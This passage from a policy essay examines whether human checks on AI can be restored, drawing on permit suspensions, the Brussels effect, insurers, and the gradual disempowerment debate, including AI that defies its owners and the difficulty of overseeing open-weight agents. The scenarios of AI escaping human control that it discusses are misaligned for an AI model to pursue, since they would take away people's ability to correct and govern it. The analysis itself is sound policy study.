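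Regulators may also struggle to keep up. In July 2026, according to PPC Land, Europe's data protection authorities warned that complaints, partly driven by AI, were stretching their resources. If complaints become easy to write but a person must still investigate them, the chance of a fine will fall.

Suspending a permit works differently. If a company earns a tenth of its revenue in one state and the state suspends its permit, it loses that income from the first day. After 22 days it has lost 0.6% of its annual revenue, more than a year's share of a certain fine on Uber's scale. After three months it has lost 2.5%, more than the whole fine. It needn't guess at the chance of being caught, because it already has been. (Lost revenue overstates lost profit somewhat, since a parked fleet costs less to run, while a fine comes straight out of profit.)

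### Whether strict rules spread

A government with a large market may be able to spread its rules beyond its borders. David Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) calls this the California effect. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, carmakers met them because they wanted to sell there, and other states later adopted them. Anu Bradford's *The Brussels Effect* (2020) argues that EU rules spread in a similar way to much of the world. It lists five conditions: a large market, regulators able to enforce the rules, a willingness to make them strict, a regulated target that can't easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to make in different versions for different places.

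The last condition is the one in doubt for human checks. A company would rather design a stop button or an activity log once and sell it everywhere. But reviewers are staff, and a platform can employ them for its drivers in Spain without doing so for its drivers in Texas. The AI Act's design rules for high-risk systems are therefore more likely to spread beyond the EU than its requirement that competent people oversee those systems.

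Some evidence from AI suggests that a rule can have effects beyond the places or people it covers. Waymo stopped its freeway rides in Arizona, Florida and Texas after California's ban, though it may have feared another incident as much as action by another regulator. Anthropic switched off two models for everyone when the American government restricted access by foreigners, because it couldn't be sure of telling them apart from other users. According to PPC Land, Kenya's data regulator adopted rules in 2026 similar to the GDPR's Article 22, requiring that people be able to contest a decision before someone who can reverse it.

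The evidence is at least as strong that a strict jurisdiction can weaken or delay its rules before others copy them. Britain loosened the rule it had inherited from the EU, Colorado replaced its law before it took effect, and the EU postponed the AI Act's oversight duties, citing costs.

Even so, Britain's looser law, Kenya's rule and, in a weaker form, Colorado's replacement law all still give people a route to a human reviewer. Mills & Reeve point out that the process Uber ran in Europe would not necessarily have been legal even under the British law. Review on request seems to be spreading, though in Michigan this form of review reached few claimants.

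### Customers, insurers and courts

A company's customers and insurers can also press for a human check. A hospital buying diagnostic software will want to know who answers for a wrong diagnosis. An insurer that can't estimate how often an agent will fail may refuse to cover it, or charge less if a person signs off on large payments. Courts already hold companies responsible for what their software tells people. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about a fare, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

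These pressures work without a regulator and apply to a company's competitors too. But they push companies to name someone to blame, who may not be able to prevent anything. An employee who signs 2,000 of an agent's decisions a day would satisfy many contracts but be a check in name only. Insurers may be better than customers at requiring a real check, because they lose money when it fails. They also have no objection to dropping it once the software's record shows that a person adds nothing.

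### Replies to the gradual disempowerment argument

Kulveit and colleagues claim that competition will gradually push people out of decisions. Of the several replies, Jedlička's bears most directly on reversals. He argues that their scenario contains only feedback that makes the problem worse and leaves out people's objections to losing influence. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–1812, and unions have gone on strike over AI in the creative industries. He expects the next protests to be better organized, because many of the workers affected are highly skilled. He also doubts that the loss of influence would be the same everywhere, because the EU, the United States and China govern their economies very differently.

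The ten cases support him in part, since public anger did bring several checks back. But his own examples are mixed. He acknowledges that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and he imagines a bloc of workers and firms that would defend AI because their livelihoods depend on it. Differences between regions would preserve human checks in some places but let companies move elsewhere.

*How to Count AIs* offers a political answer, that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. Jan Kulveit had already responded to such arguments in *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*. He says each answer is reasonable on its own, since states can regulate economies and culture can influence states. But AI reduces every system's reliance on people at the same time, so passing the problem from the economy to the state puts more strain on the state. *How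 Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly warns that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. It counts disempowerment as permanent only if no realistic means of restoring that influence remain, which is a high bar for pessimists. By that definition, a country has not been permanently disempowered, however much it has automated, if its courts can still order a ministry to switch off its software and the ministry obeys.

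Other critics accept much of the argument but expect a different outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* holds that the argument's most convincing versions depend either on AI that doesn't do what its owners want or on a few people gaining power. One reader who replied to Kulveit and colleagues online also thought concentrated power more likely than complete disempowerment. Concentrated power matters for reversals because human checks have tended to return quickly when someone who didn't profit from the system could stop it. If a few companies or officials controlled the most capable AI, they could restore human checks, but everyone else would have to persuade them to.

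### Which uses of AI resemble the past cases

The table compares some uses of AI with the cases they most resemble.

| Use of AI | Closest past case | What would help a regulator | What would get in the way | Likeliest check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening job applicants and borrowers | Uber's account closures | The people affected are local, and decisions can wait | Rejected people rarely learn why | Review by a person, easily reduced to a formality |
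| Driverless vehicles | Cruise and Waymo | Permits | The check ends once the company proves the fault is corrected | A trained driver, or limits on where cars go |
| Trading and payments | Share trading | Transactions pass through regulated firms | No time for approval | Automatic limits |
| Medical diagnosis | Boeing 737 MAX | Licensed products and doctors | Doctors may lose practice | Approval by a doctor, with required training |
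| Agents inside firms | Knight Capital's router | Damage to outsiders, when it happens | Outsiders can't see the work | The firm's own pauses |
| Agents sold across borders | None | Control over sales to local customers | The operator and its computers may be abroad | Withdrawal from one market |

The first four uses each affect something in a particular place, such as a road, a patient or a bank account, and somebody there needs a license or has assets that a court can reach. An authority can insist on some kind of check in each, even if the software works well.

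Agents inside firms are different because when a company lets AI choose its suppliers or write its software, no customer receives a decision letter and no regulator issues a permit. A company that later decides it has given up too much control can bring people back, and some probably will. But it alone would bear the cost, so the competition argument is strongest here. The closest existing or proposed rules are employment laws on dismissal and congressional drafts that would put evaluators inside AI companies, though the drafts would cover only a handful of firms.

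To regulate AI agents sold across borders, a government might try to control the hardware they run on. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to track advanced AI chips and add firmware that reports the chips' location, to keep them out of terrorists' hands. A government could use similar information to require permits for large data centers, which can't be moved to avoid inspection. The requirement would cover the biggest providers on its own territory, but not data centers in a country that wanted the business, unless that country agreed to the same rule.

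Human checks would be even harder to restore once a developer has released a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), because anyone with suitable computers can run a copy and there is no single operator to suspend. California could stop Cruise by writing to one company, but a regulator who wanted a human check on a freely available agent would have to find everyone who used it. The regulator could still impose duties on those users wherever their agents closed an account, made a payment or drove a car.
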